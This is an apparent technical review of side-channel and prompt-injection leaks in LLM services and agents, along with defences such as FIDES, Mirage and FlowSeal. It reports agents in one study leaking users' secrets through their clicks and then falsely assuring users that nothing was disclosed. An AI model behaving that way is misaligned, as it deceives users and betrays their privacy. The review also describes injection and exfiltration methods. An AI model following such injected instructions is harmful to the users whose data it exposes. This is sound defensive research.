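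They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including fixing bugs, analysing contracts and reasoning about medical cases. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents. The classifier identified the task with 85.3 percent accuracy when all the agents talked to one another, and 86.0 percent when a central planner coordinated them. From a single agent's traffic, it still managed 66.5 and 78.0 percent. It did much worse, at 52 percent, when the researchers trained it on one way of organising the team and tested it on the other. (The paper's abstract gives higher figures: 97.7 percent for models, 76.7 for prompts and up to 90.7 for team tasks.)

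The benchmark suggests that hiding packet sizes would not be enough. Without any information about the amount of data, the classifier could still identify a team's task from the timing of its work in 54.0 to 58.7 percent of cases. Rewording prompts reduced the accuracy of model identification from 93.2 to 69.5 percent.

But the researchers made the job fairly easy for the observer, who knew every possible answer in advance and knew when each task started and finished. The models ran on the researchers' own server, and every agent in the teams used the same small model. On a commercial service, an observer would face unfamiliar tasks and overlapping traffic.

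### Shared caches

The second kind of leak doesn't require access to anyone's connection. A model must process the whole prompt before it can answer. For each token, it calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which it reuses when processing later tokens. The service stores these in a KV cache.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that start with the same text have identical keys and values up to the first difference. The service can reuse these, which saves a lot of work because many prompts start with the same long instructions. But reuse also makes the first token of a reply arrive sooner if someone has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

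*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a clinic's software starts every prompt with the same instructions, followed by a patient's name and condition. The attacker is another customer of the same service and knows the instructions.

1. The attacker sends the instructions followed by a guess at the name.
2. The attacker times the first token of the reply.
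3. A fast reply means the guess is probably in the cache, so the clinic has probably asked about someone with that name. After a slow reply, the attacker tries another name.
4. Once a name matches, the attacker adds it to the known text and starts guessing the condition.

As with the password check that stopped early, the attacker can recover the secret one piece at a time. Averaging is harder here because the attacker's guess also enters the cache, which may make a second try fast even if the guess was wrong.

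Yan and Zhang tested several such attacks on an undefended server, using settings that favoured the attacker. One attack, which tried to identify the first token of a secret from 467 possibilities, succeeded 92.4 percent of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, 33.4 percent on one with 8 billion and 6.2 percent on one with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a cache hit saves more time and is easier to detect. Another attack sent many guesses together and used the order of the replies, because the server first processed the prompts that best matched its cache. It succeeded 68 to 82 percent of the time.

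Yan and Zhang cite a 2025 audit by Gu and colleagues, which showed that outsiders can use timing to detect when a commercial service reuses part of an earlier prompt, too. vLLM, the model-serving program whose password check leaked through timing, now lets operators add a "salt" to each request. Only requests with the same salt share cached text, so an operator can give each customer a separate cache.

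### What the defences leave and what they cost

The table compares defences against both kinds of leak. The first three rows give the score for recognising the money laundering topic with GPT-4o mini, and the next two give the score for telling cached replies from uncached ones. Guessing would score about 50 percent in all five. The last row gives the success rate for finding the first token of a secret on the 14-billion-parameter model, where guessing would almost always fail.

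| Defence | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data with each piece of text |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Random delay that imitates uncached replies | 96.2% | 67% | 10 milliseconds on average |
| Delay to the time of a slow uncached reply | 96.2% | 53% | 35 milliseconds on average |
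| Separate cache for each user | 92.4% | 0.5% | 44 to 46 percent longer wait for the first token |

Random padding works poorly partly because it doesn't change when packets arrive. Like other noise, it also averages out over a long answer.

McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for the comparison because their defences worked unusually poorly on it. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models, and fake packets reduced the size-based score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0 to 72.1 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time and still scored 83.5 percent. But at a ratio of 10,000 to one, fewer than one in 200 of the alarms for that model would be correct, so a defence can leave a high score and still make mass searches impractical.

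This supports Microsoft's view that padding on Azure has reduced the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk, at least for searches through everyone's traffic, but it is less reassuring for someone already being watched.

McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers about the attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral does something similar. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

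To eliminate the traffic leak, a service would have to make every answer look the same from outside. For example, it could send one fixed-size packet every 50 milliseconds for exactly a minute. Even a one-word answer would then take 1,200 packets, and no answer could be longer than what fits in a minute. NetShaper, a system for network traffic in general, offers a compromise. It sends data at regular intervals and sets a mathematical limit on the leak, which operators can tighten by accepting more overhead.

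Users can also turn streaming off where a service allows it, and receive the whole answer at once. An observer then sees little more than the answer's total size and how long it took. But Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie showed in 2024 that the total time can still indicate which language a model is translating into.

### Mirage

Separate caches stop the cache attacks but lose the savings from sharing. Yan and Zhang designed Mirage to keep the shared cache and delay replies only when someone seems to be guessing. Mirage looks for guessing by counting how many continuations of the same sensitive opening someone tries, since an attacker has to try many and an ordinary user has little reason to.

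By default, the first continuation gets a reply at normal speed. If the same user quickly tries a second, Mirage locks that opening for them. It then delays every reply until a slow uncached reply would have arrived, whether or not the text was in the cache. It delays all later tokens by the same amount, because releasing the accumulated tokens in a burst would reveal the delay. The count of continuations falls gradually while the user is idle, taking about 138 seconds to drop from two to one.

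The processor can work on other requests during the delay. On the 8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds to start, the same as without a defence. A request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. Under heavy load, the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches. None of the main attacks succeeded more than 0.4 percent of the time.

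A patient attacker can wait for the count to fall and then use the free guess again. In Yan and Zhang's realistic test of this, the attacker chose from eight candidates and succeeded about 12 percent of the time, no better than the 12.5 percent expected by chance. In their idealised test, the attacker succeeded 76.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent expected by chance.

The idealised attacker had three advantages. The count returned to zero before every guess, the victim's text stayed in the cache throughout, and the attacker's own guesses never interfered with it. Yan and Zhang argue that the first two can't occur together in practice. The count would take hours to fall, and by then other customers' prompts would have pushed the victim's text out of the cache. This argument is convincing for a busy server but less so for a quiet one.

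The realistic result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both tests used the smallest model, on which the simple timing attack rarely worked even without a defence. The tests don't show how a patient attacker would do against a larger model, where the timing difference is clearer. Providers can also delay the first request so that attackers no longer get an undelayed guess, but ordinary users then wait 417 milliseconds instead of 150. Counting repeated guesses as well as new ones reduced the idealised attacker's success to 25.5 percent.

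### What "provable" covers

Mirage's proof covers guesses about an opening that Mirage has already locked. Let δ be the largest difference in probability that any test could find between the timing of cached and uncached replies. δ is 0 if the timings look identical and 1 if they are always distinguishable. Yan and Zhang proved that each guess reveals at most δ bits, so an attacker needs at least about 1/δ guesses for each bit of the secret.

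The proof assumes that Mirage has recognised the opening as sensitive and that it counts all the attacker's guesses together. Mirage pools anonymous users but counts each authenticated user separately, so whether it counts an attacker's guesses together depends on how hard it is to obtain many verified accounts. The proof also assumes that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more than the first token's timing does.

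Yan and Zhang estimate δ from the scores of classifiers trained to distinguish the delayed replies. On the smallest model, a classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. This converts to a δ of about 0.06, or at least 17 guesses per bit. On the largest model, one of their classifiers scored 0.63, which converts to a δ of 0.26, or about four guesses per bit. A better classifier might find a larger difference.

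The proof shows how a given timing difference limits the attacker, but not that the difference is small on a particular server. It also leaves out the free first guess, packet sizes and the number of tokens in a reply.

### Models on a user's own computer

People can avoid both network observers and other customers by running a model on their own computer, but other programs on the machine may still be able to spy on it. A model produces each token as a number, and the software looks up the matching text in a table. The lookup leaves a trace in the processor's cache, as table lookups do in the attacks on AES.

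In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) used these traces to reconstruct answers. Their spying program needs no special privileges, but it has to share a processor core with the model, and the attacker must first calibrate it by sending prompts to the model. In one test, 250 prompts and about six minutes were enough for this calibration. A single trace identified the right token less than 1 percent of the time, so the researchers trained another language model to turn whole sequences of traces into text. On general conversations, an AI judge rated 57 to 87 percent of the reconstructed answers as having the same meaning as the originals. On a live agent running in OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, the figure was 30 percent for the first part of each answer.

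Turning off core sharing blocks the attack but can slow the computer by 25 to 35 percent. Shuffling the table or restarting the model only makes the attacker practise again. Weiss and colleagues don't discuss the constant-time remedy of reading the whole table every time. The added delay might be acceptable here. A table of 128,000 entries at 40 bytes each is about 5 megabytes. A modern processor can read that in roughly a millisecond, while the model typically takes 10 to 30 milliseconds to produce a token. The software would also have to hide the length of each piece of text when copying it out.

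## What an AI agent's actions reveal about the data it reads

A chatbot leaks data mainly through the traffic and caches of the service that runs it. An agent can leak data in the same ways, but it also acts on the outside world by sending emails, opening web pages or booking meetings. If private data affects what the agent does, anyone who sees the action learns something about the data, even if the agent never repeats it.

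### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent is a program built around a language model. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as `read_emails` and `send_message`. The model outputs either an answer or a call to one of the tools. If it outputs a call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop continues until the model outputs an answer.

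The model receives the user's instructions and the tool results as one long text and can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in data the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. If one of the emails tells the agent to forward the user's mail to an attacker, the agent may obey.

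The user may not notice when an agent leaks private data. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in a web page's title and description, which many assistants load automatically when someone mentions a link. The agent sent private data to the attacker in about 89 percent of 480 runs. Safety checks on the agent's final answer missed 95 percent of the successful attacks. The researchers tested only one small model, so the attack may succeed much less often against the best current models.

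### Labels on data and checks on tool calls

Information-flow control limits the damage from an attack without relying on the model to recognise it. As Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains, the program labels all the data the agent reads, passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from it, and checks them before each tool call. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or could come from an attacker, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

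Suppose Alex's agent reads an email from Priya about quarterly sales and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Anything the agent writes after reading both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without Alex's approval.

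Here is a labelled tool call, simplified from Microsoft's example and with invented names:

```
tool:     SendMessageToChannel
channel:  Launch planning
content:  "The product comes out on Friday"
labels:
    whole call:  untrusted, public
    content:     trusted, readable by Alex and Priya
```

The label on the whole call shows that the agent had already read untrusted data when it decided to send the message, so a prompt injection could have caused the call. The program looks up the channel's members and sends the message if they are only Alex and Priya, but asks the user first if Marco is also a member. If the whole call had been trusted, this policy would have allowed the message in either case, because no attacker could have prompted it.

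### What a choice of action reveals

A harmless message can reveal a secret if whether the agent sends it depends on that secret. Suppose a director tells an agent to check a private email and, if the board has approved a merger, to ask a caterer for a quote. The request doesn't mention the merger, but a caterer who knows about the arrangement learns the board's decision from whether the request arrives. This reveals one bit of information, or less if one decision was more likely than the other.

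In general, if an observer can distinguish k sequences of actions, one run of the agent reveals at most log₂ k bits. Doing nothing counts as one of the sequences. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, points out that this limit holds however much data the agent read before choosing. Over n runs there are kⁿ possible combinations, so the observer learns at most

log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k

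bits. With four sequences, that is 2 bits per run. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits. Six runs have only 4,096 possible combinations, too few to give each PIN its own, but seven have 16,384. Seven runs could therefore reveal the PIN.

The runs reach this maximum only if each one reveals a different part of the PIN. An agent is unlikely to do that by accident, but an attacker could use a prompt injection to make it do so. Any four-digit PIN can be written in base 4 with at most seven digits, and the agent could use each digit to choose which of four web pages to open. It could also make all seven choices in one run, which allows the same 16,384 possible sequences.

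### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that hides untrusted data from the model that plans its actions. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. To summarise emails, for example, the planning model calls a separate model, which has no access to tools, to write the summary into a new variable, and then sends that variable. An injected instruction in an email can spoil the summary but can't change who receives it.

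For secret data, they proved that label checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. This means that if any sequence of steps the agent might carry out were repeated with different secrets, the public results would not change. Let g be the combined effect of the steps on the stored data. If two versions of the data, d₁ and d₂, have the same public part, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public part.

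Explicit secrecy rules out copying a secret into a public message, because a different secret would produce a different message. But it allows the leak to the caterer. If the board approves the merger, the agent reads the email and sends the caterer a standard request for a quote. Explicit secrecy permits this because the same steps would send the same request whatever the email contained, and it doesn't compare this run with the one in which the agent sends nothing.

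Noninterference would rule out the leak, since it requires that changing the secret changes nothing an observer can see. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive. In practice, an agent that had used a tool that might read secret data could no longer use any tool that might change public data. For example, an assistant that had opened a private mailbox couldn't then contact anyone outside.

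They acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer "limited information", and that their model doesn't cover timing or packet length. Their choice is easy to defend, because an assistant that can't act on what it reads isn't very useful. But how much an observer can infer depends on how many sequences are possible and how often the agent runs, and explicit secrecy doesn't limit either of these.

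### Labels for a single yes or no

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something about the hidden data. For instance, a user might ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can have the separate model answer yes or no, and use software to prevent any other output. If the answer is yes, the separate model puts the meeting details into a variable for the calendar tool.

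FIDES can include the type of answer in its label. A yes or no carries the least information, followed by a choice from a fixed list and then free text, which has no limit. A policy can let the agent act on a yes or no from an untrusted email but not on free text from it. An attacker who wrote the email then controls only one bit of the agent's plan, which is too little to give it new instructions. A yes or no about a secret likewise reveals at most one bit of it.

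However, these labels don't add up the information in several answers. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the higher-ranking type, so two yes-or-no answers together get the same label as one. Fourteen such answers are enough to identify a PIN. Anyone who relies on these labels to limit a leak must also limit the number of answers.

Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested, because most of the test tasks didn't need it.

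### Tests of FIDES and Prudentia

The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With GPT-4o as the model and no defence, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected attacks. FIDES carried out 21 without label checks and none with them. Adding label checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but reduced its average task completion across the four settings from 84 to 42 percent. FIDES averaged 50 percent with the checks. Its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1.

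A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the agent does what the attacker asked, so it doesn't measure what an observer could infer from the agent's ordinary actions.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that completion rates alone undervalue label checks. Many agents already ask the user to approve any action that could do harm, and label checks can show which of these requests are unnecessary. The paper's agent, Prudentia, is based on FIDES but gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid actions that would need approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, the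 user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The last column is the total number of approvals across the tasks that the agent completed.

| Agent | Completed without approvals | Completed with approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
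| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed 34 fewer approvals than FIDES and about 45 fewer than the ordinary agent. The benefit depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, but with the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 and FIDES 7.8. Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the setting, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES.

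No attacks succeeded against Prudentia on AgentDojo, but Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would refuse any action that came from an injection. On WASP, a benchmark that uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia stopped every attack without needing any approvals, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of tests. The tasks suited Prudentia because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading anything other users had written.

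Vouching for a document means the agent may safely follow it, but doesn't give the agent permission to share its contents. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users give blanket permission to share secret data, but decided against it because whether sharing is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

### Facts that agents give away without an attack

Some people run a research agent on their own computer to keep their questions private. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, showed that an internet provider could still infer much of what they asked. These agents visit 70 to 140 websites for each question, and the provider can often see the names of the sites, though not the pages. (AgentPrint, by contrast, used the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent in the cloud.)

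Jeong and colleagues used a language model to reconstruct questions from the names of the sites an agent visited and the times of its visits. By their own measure of similarity, the model recovered more than 73 percent of a question's purpose and subject matter. Over several sessions, it correctly inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack still worked when the observer could see only 60 percent of the sites, but the researchers assumed that the user wasn't hiding the sites with a VPN or a similar service.

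The websites themselves can also learn from an agent's choices. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that learns a private fact on one site reveals it on the next. In one task, the agent checks a trade union's membership list for the user and then signs the user up for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or through none. The user has told the agent not to give any website their personal details, so it should register without an organisation. In 90.3 percent of sessions in which the agent had read the user's affiliation, it registered through the matching organisation.

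Across 100 tasks and 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that knew a secret revealed it 61.1 percent of the time. None of the sites contained a prompt injection or asked for the secret. In sessions where the agent had explicitly noted that it must not share the information, it still did so 56.7 percent of the time. In 34.5 percent of the sessions with a leak, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

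Agents probably leak less often in everyday browsing than in the test, where every site offered an option that matched the secret. But the general option was always available and worked just as well, so the agents didn't need to reveal anything. Their false assurances suggest that they don't treat a click as a disclosure. *SPILLage* (2026) points out that checking what an agent types doesn't help here either, because the information is in what the agent clicks, filters or scrolls to.

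### Questions disguised as links

An attacker who controls a website can learn more by choosing which options to offer the agent. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents Snoop, a system that does this. The attacker adds a link for "additional references" to a page that the agent is likely to visit. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers links on different topics. The agent follows the one most relevant to its task, and the site then offers links on narrower topics.

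In one example, a user asks an agent why flu can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The attacker's site first offers links on clinical outcomes and biological mechanisms. The agent follows the link on mechanisms, then one on immune response. The attacker learns a good deal about the question from these choices without seeing it.

When the site offered four links, the agent's choice revealed what it was looking for 93.8 percent of the time. With 16 links, accuracy fell to 50 percent. Snoop therefore uses a series of choices with only a few options each. The researchers also tried to extract information from the number, order and timing of the agent's requests, but these signals were less reliable.

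The main experiment used four agents with three models each. The agents answered 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and 378 questions from conversations with 26 user personas. Snoop obtained a usable series of choices in 94 percent of the Stack Exchange trials. From these choices, it identified the main concepts in each question with an F1 score of 0.89, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. It reconstructed the personas' profiles with a score of 0.80.

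Snoop needed about 6.5 probes per Stack Exchange question. If each probe offered four links, the agent's choices would reveal at most 13 bits, slightly less than a four-digit PIN. The wording of a question contains far more, but the attacker needs only the subject. To check that the information came from the agent's choices, the researchers replaced them with random ones. The score for the agent they tested fell from 0.81 to 0.10.

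They made the attacker's job easier by placing the link on about 2,600 pages that agents had visited early in their searches during trial runs. A real attacker would have to get links onto suitable pages without knowing what users would ask.

FIDES reduced the score on Stack Exchange only from 0.89 to 0.87, and none of the other three defences reduced any score by more than 0.03. The agent's requests contain no private text, so there is no copied secret to block. A stricter policy could require approval for every click after the agent has read an untrusted page, but a research agent would then have to ask about almost every link it found.

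### FlowSeal and leaks by omission

An agent can also reveal a secret by what it leaves unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to learn about a man's health from someone else's agent, which has his records. The attacker creates a shared page of true and false statements about the man's health and asks the agent to delete the ones that don't match the records. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves on the page are the true ones. The attack revealed 75.6 percent of the sensitive items when the defence consisted of detailed privacy instructions to the model.

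Their own defence, FlowSeal, uses a program rather than the model to decide when to apply the privacy rules. The program intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't authorised, a separate language model compares the proposed output with the records and allows or blocks it. FlowSeal reduced the leak by omission to 2.3 percent of the sensitive items. Across all the attacks in the simulated tests, the figure was between 0 and 3.3 percent.

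Shim and colleagues proved that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake. That model can miss a secret that the agent has paraphrased, and it sometimes blocks a harmless message that merely mentions a record.

FlowSeal added about two cents to the cost of each run and increased latency by 37 percent. With it, the agent completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9 percent with the best of the other defences. But in tests where the owner would have consented to sharing private information if asked, the agent shared it only 32.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent with four other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often.

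The checking model is hard to replace with a simple rule. When it was set to block everything, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When it was set to allow everything, an attack disguised as a request to help with a shared document obtained 24.9 percent of the sensitive items, compared with 0.5 percent when it worked normally.

FlowSeal's threat model leaves out prompt injection and traffic analysis. FlowSeal checks what a message contains but not why the agent is sending it, so it would probably allow the request to the caterer.

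### Which tasks each mitigation rules out

The most thorough remedy is to fix the agent's plan before it reads any private data. Only one sequence of actions is then possible, so the sequence reveals log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An observer may still learn something from the length of a message or the time the agent took to write it. An agent with a fixed plan can summarise some emails and send the summary to a colleague, but it can't do any task in which the next step depends on the data, such as creating an event only if someone has requested a meeting. Such tasks make up 5 percent of AgentDojo's workplace tasks, 10 percent of its travel tasks, 43 percent of its Slack tasks and 44 percent of its banking tasks.

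If the agent has to respond to the data, its developer can restrict it to a fixed set of messages. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a program that replaces anything outside the set with a single rejection message. With |D| permitted messages, each one sent carries at most

log₂(|D| + 1)

bits, even if an attacker controls the model. An agent that can only accept an invitation, decline it or suggest another time therefore reveals at most 2 bits per reply. This rules out tasks that require the agent to write something new for an outsider, such as a summary or an explanation.

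Neither of these measures limits how often the agent runs, but a leakage budget can. It adds up how much each run could leak and stops the agent when the total reaches a set limit. With a budget of 4 bits, an agent with four possible sequences could run twice, which would still leave about 625 possible PINs. The total has to cover all the agent's requests. Lan and colleagues found that splitting a secret across several requests reduced the leakage in any single request by 73 percent and got past simple filters. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) proposes such a running total, which also limits leaks in encodings that the monitor doesn't recognise.

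*L3M* also counts how much private data the agent has read, since it can't leak more than that. An agent that has read 64 bytes and sends two 50-byte requests can leak at most 64 bytes, not 100. Budgets rule out assistants that must keep responding to the same private data, such as one that answers invitations every day from a private calendar. Like the Orange Book's limits, they also don't account for how much each bit matters, even though a single bit can reveal the board's decision on the merger.

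Decoys hide the agent's real choice among others. Liang and colleagues propose that the agent download every page linked from the one it is reading, whatever its task, and then choose among the copies on its own computer. If it needs other pages, it requests them together with randomly chosen ones. This reduced Snoop's score on Stack Exchange from 0.89 to 0.39, but the agent downloaded 4.3 times as many pages and took 1.3 times as long. Snoop still identified 91 percent of the true concepts, but mixed them with many false ones. An observer who follows someone over many sessions may learn to tell the true concepts from the false ones, because real interests recur and random decoys mostly don't. Jeong and colleagues tried decoy questions and visiting fewer distinctive sites, which made their attack 29 percent less effective on average.

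Decoys work for reading, but not for most actions with consequences. An agent can open ten pages to hide its interest in one, but it can't reasonably buy ten plane tickets to hide a destination. Sometimes the user can make the action the same in every case, for example by having the agent ask the caterer for a quote whatever the board decides. That would eliminate the leak, though some of the requests would be unnecessary.

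An agent that needs human approval can still take on any task, but it can't work alone. Approval also depends on the user noticing what an action would reveal, and a request to a caterer or a link about immune response looks harmless in an approval box. Microsoft warns that constant requests make people less vigilant. On WASP, the ordinary agent needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals on average just to post a comment or upvote a post. A research agent that visits 100 websites to answer one question would need far more, and few people would read them all carefully.

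## How engineers justify leaving a leak in place

In nearly every system described so far, someone has decided to leave a leak open. FIDES, for instance, provides a weaker guarantee than noninterference so that an assistant can still act on what it reads. Engineers usually give one of four reasons for such decisions: the product doesn't promise to stop the attack, the leak has a proven limit, the exposure is too small to justify a repair, or nobody has seen a real attack.

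### Attacks from the same machine

OpenSSL's *Security Policy* lists attacks that the cryptographic library does not claim to resist, including side channels on the same physical system, flaws in the processor, and measurements of power or electromagnetic emissions. The project may still fix such a problem, but it won't class it as a vulnerability or issue a CVE, the catalogue number that many administrators use to decide what to patch. Those administrators may therefore miss the fix.

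A library's developers have to accept some limit of this kind, because they can't choose the processor or decide who else uses the machine. But other developers set different limits. Botan's *Threat Model* assumes that an attacker can run code on the same processor and study its caches and branch predictor. Mbed TLS's developers make no guarantee against local attacks that use something other than timing, and tell users who face them to rely on the platform. They also warn that the library's block ciphers do not yet have full protection, and describe workarounds.

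The main objection to a scope policy is that it shifts responsibility for the leak to someone who may not know about it. AMD tells programmers to rely on constant-time code, and OpenSSL treats attacks that defeat such code, like GoFetch, as out of scope, so a customer on a shared server may get no protection from either.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Chip makers rely on a policy that defines which attacks are in scope for trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE protects a program from the owner of the computer it runs on. The processor encrypts what the program keeps in main memory and can issue an attestation, a signed statement that a genuine chip is running particular code. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a TEE can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its own machines are computing.

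In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker read and change protected data. KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, says the board costs less than €50. WireTap only observes the traffic between processor and memory, using equipment that costs about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail extends WireTap to the DDR5 memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

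Listening works because the encryption is deterministic, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. When the processor signs an attestation, it uses a secret number k a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a table. The attackers build a dictionary of encrypted table entries, see which one the program selects, and learn those bits of k. One signature was enough to recover an Intel attestation key, since anyone who knows k can calculate the private key, as in EUCLEAK. Constant-time code hides which address the program reads, but not whether two encrypted values are equal, so it doesn't prevent this attack.

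With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false attestation for a program that has no protection. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this against BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain system that processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have traded ahead of its users without being detected. The researchers also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own.

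### What Intel and AMD had promised

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. It had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel likewise says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position. Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE for the two earlier attacks, but noted that an optional integrity mode on some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

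Intel can fairly say that it had disclosed the limit. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a design paper Intel first published in 2021, explains how the limit arose. Intel's earlier TEE for desktop processors used a tree of counters to detect altered or replayed memory. Each additional level of the tree multiplied the protected memory by eight, but the processor had to fetch more data to check it. Expanding the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, the increase Chuang and colleagues cite, would have taken four more levels. Intel removed the tree from its server design to save time and memory.

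In the paper's comparison table, the new design still gets a "Yes" for protecting confidentiality against hardware attacks, but with an asterisk. According to the note, the protection holds only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, and not while the system is changing it. An attacker with an interposer on a running machine doesn't meet that condition, because they see the data continually.

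The strongest objection comes from the same paper, which says most owners of cloud hardware would like to tell customers that "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". A customer who believed that would reasonably have expected protection against the person with the best access to the motherboard. Some blockchain networks went further and let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever their machine was.

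*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, defends excluding physical attacks because they require possession of the running machine and specialised equipment, while defences against them cost much more. It leaves physical security to the host. Attackers still need possession of the machine, but a €50 board has weakened the argument about equipment. Smartcard makers face the same kind of attacker and have to include physical attacks in their evaluations.

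### Proving where a machine is

Intel advises keeping the servers in secure buildings, but a remote customer can't check this from an ordinary attestation. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that the attestation certifies what code is running but not where. They propose combining it with evidence from a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified.

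*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simpler scheme. The organisation that manages a machine reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. A customer checks the normal attestation, then checks that the attestation and the organisation's certificate identify the same chip. Someone who has extracted an attestation key from a machine at home can't use the organisation's certificate, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

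Both schemes assume that the organisation won't attack its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack, which seems reasonable for a large provider and an ordinary customer. But the customer must then trust the operator again, at least with physical access. Sakurai thinks that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption on existing processors.

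### Rounding response times

A proven bound is a stronger reason for leaving a leak open, because users then know how much an attacker can learn. Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, combined blinding with bucketing. The server blinds each input, as in the RSA defence, then holds each reply until the next of a few fixed times. If those times are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 milliseconds, the server sends the reply for a 2.1-millisecond decryption at 3 milliseconds.

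Because of the blinding, each time depends on the key and a fresh random number, and the attacker can't influence it by choosing the message. The order of the times therefore reveals nothing. All the attacker can learn from is how many replies arrived at each of the five times. With b possible times and n replies, each count is between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵇ combinations of counts. The leak is at most

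b log₂(n + 1)

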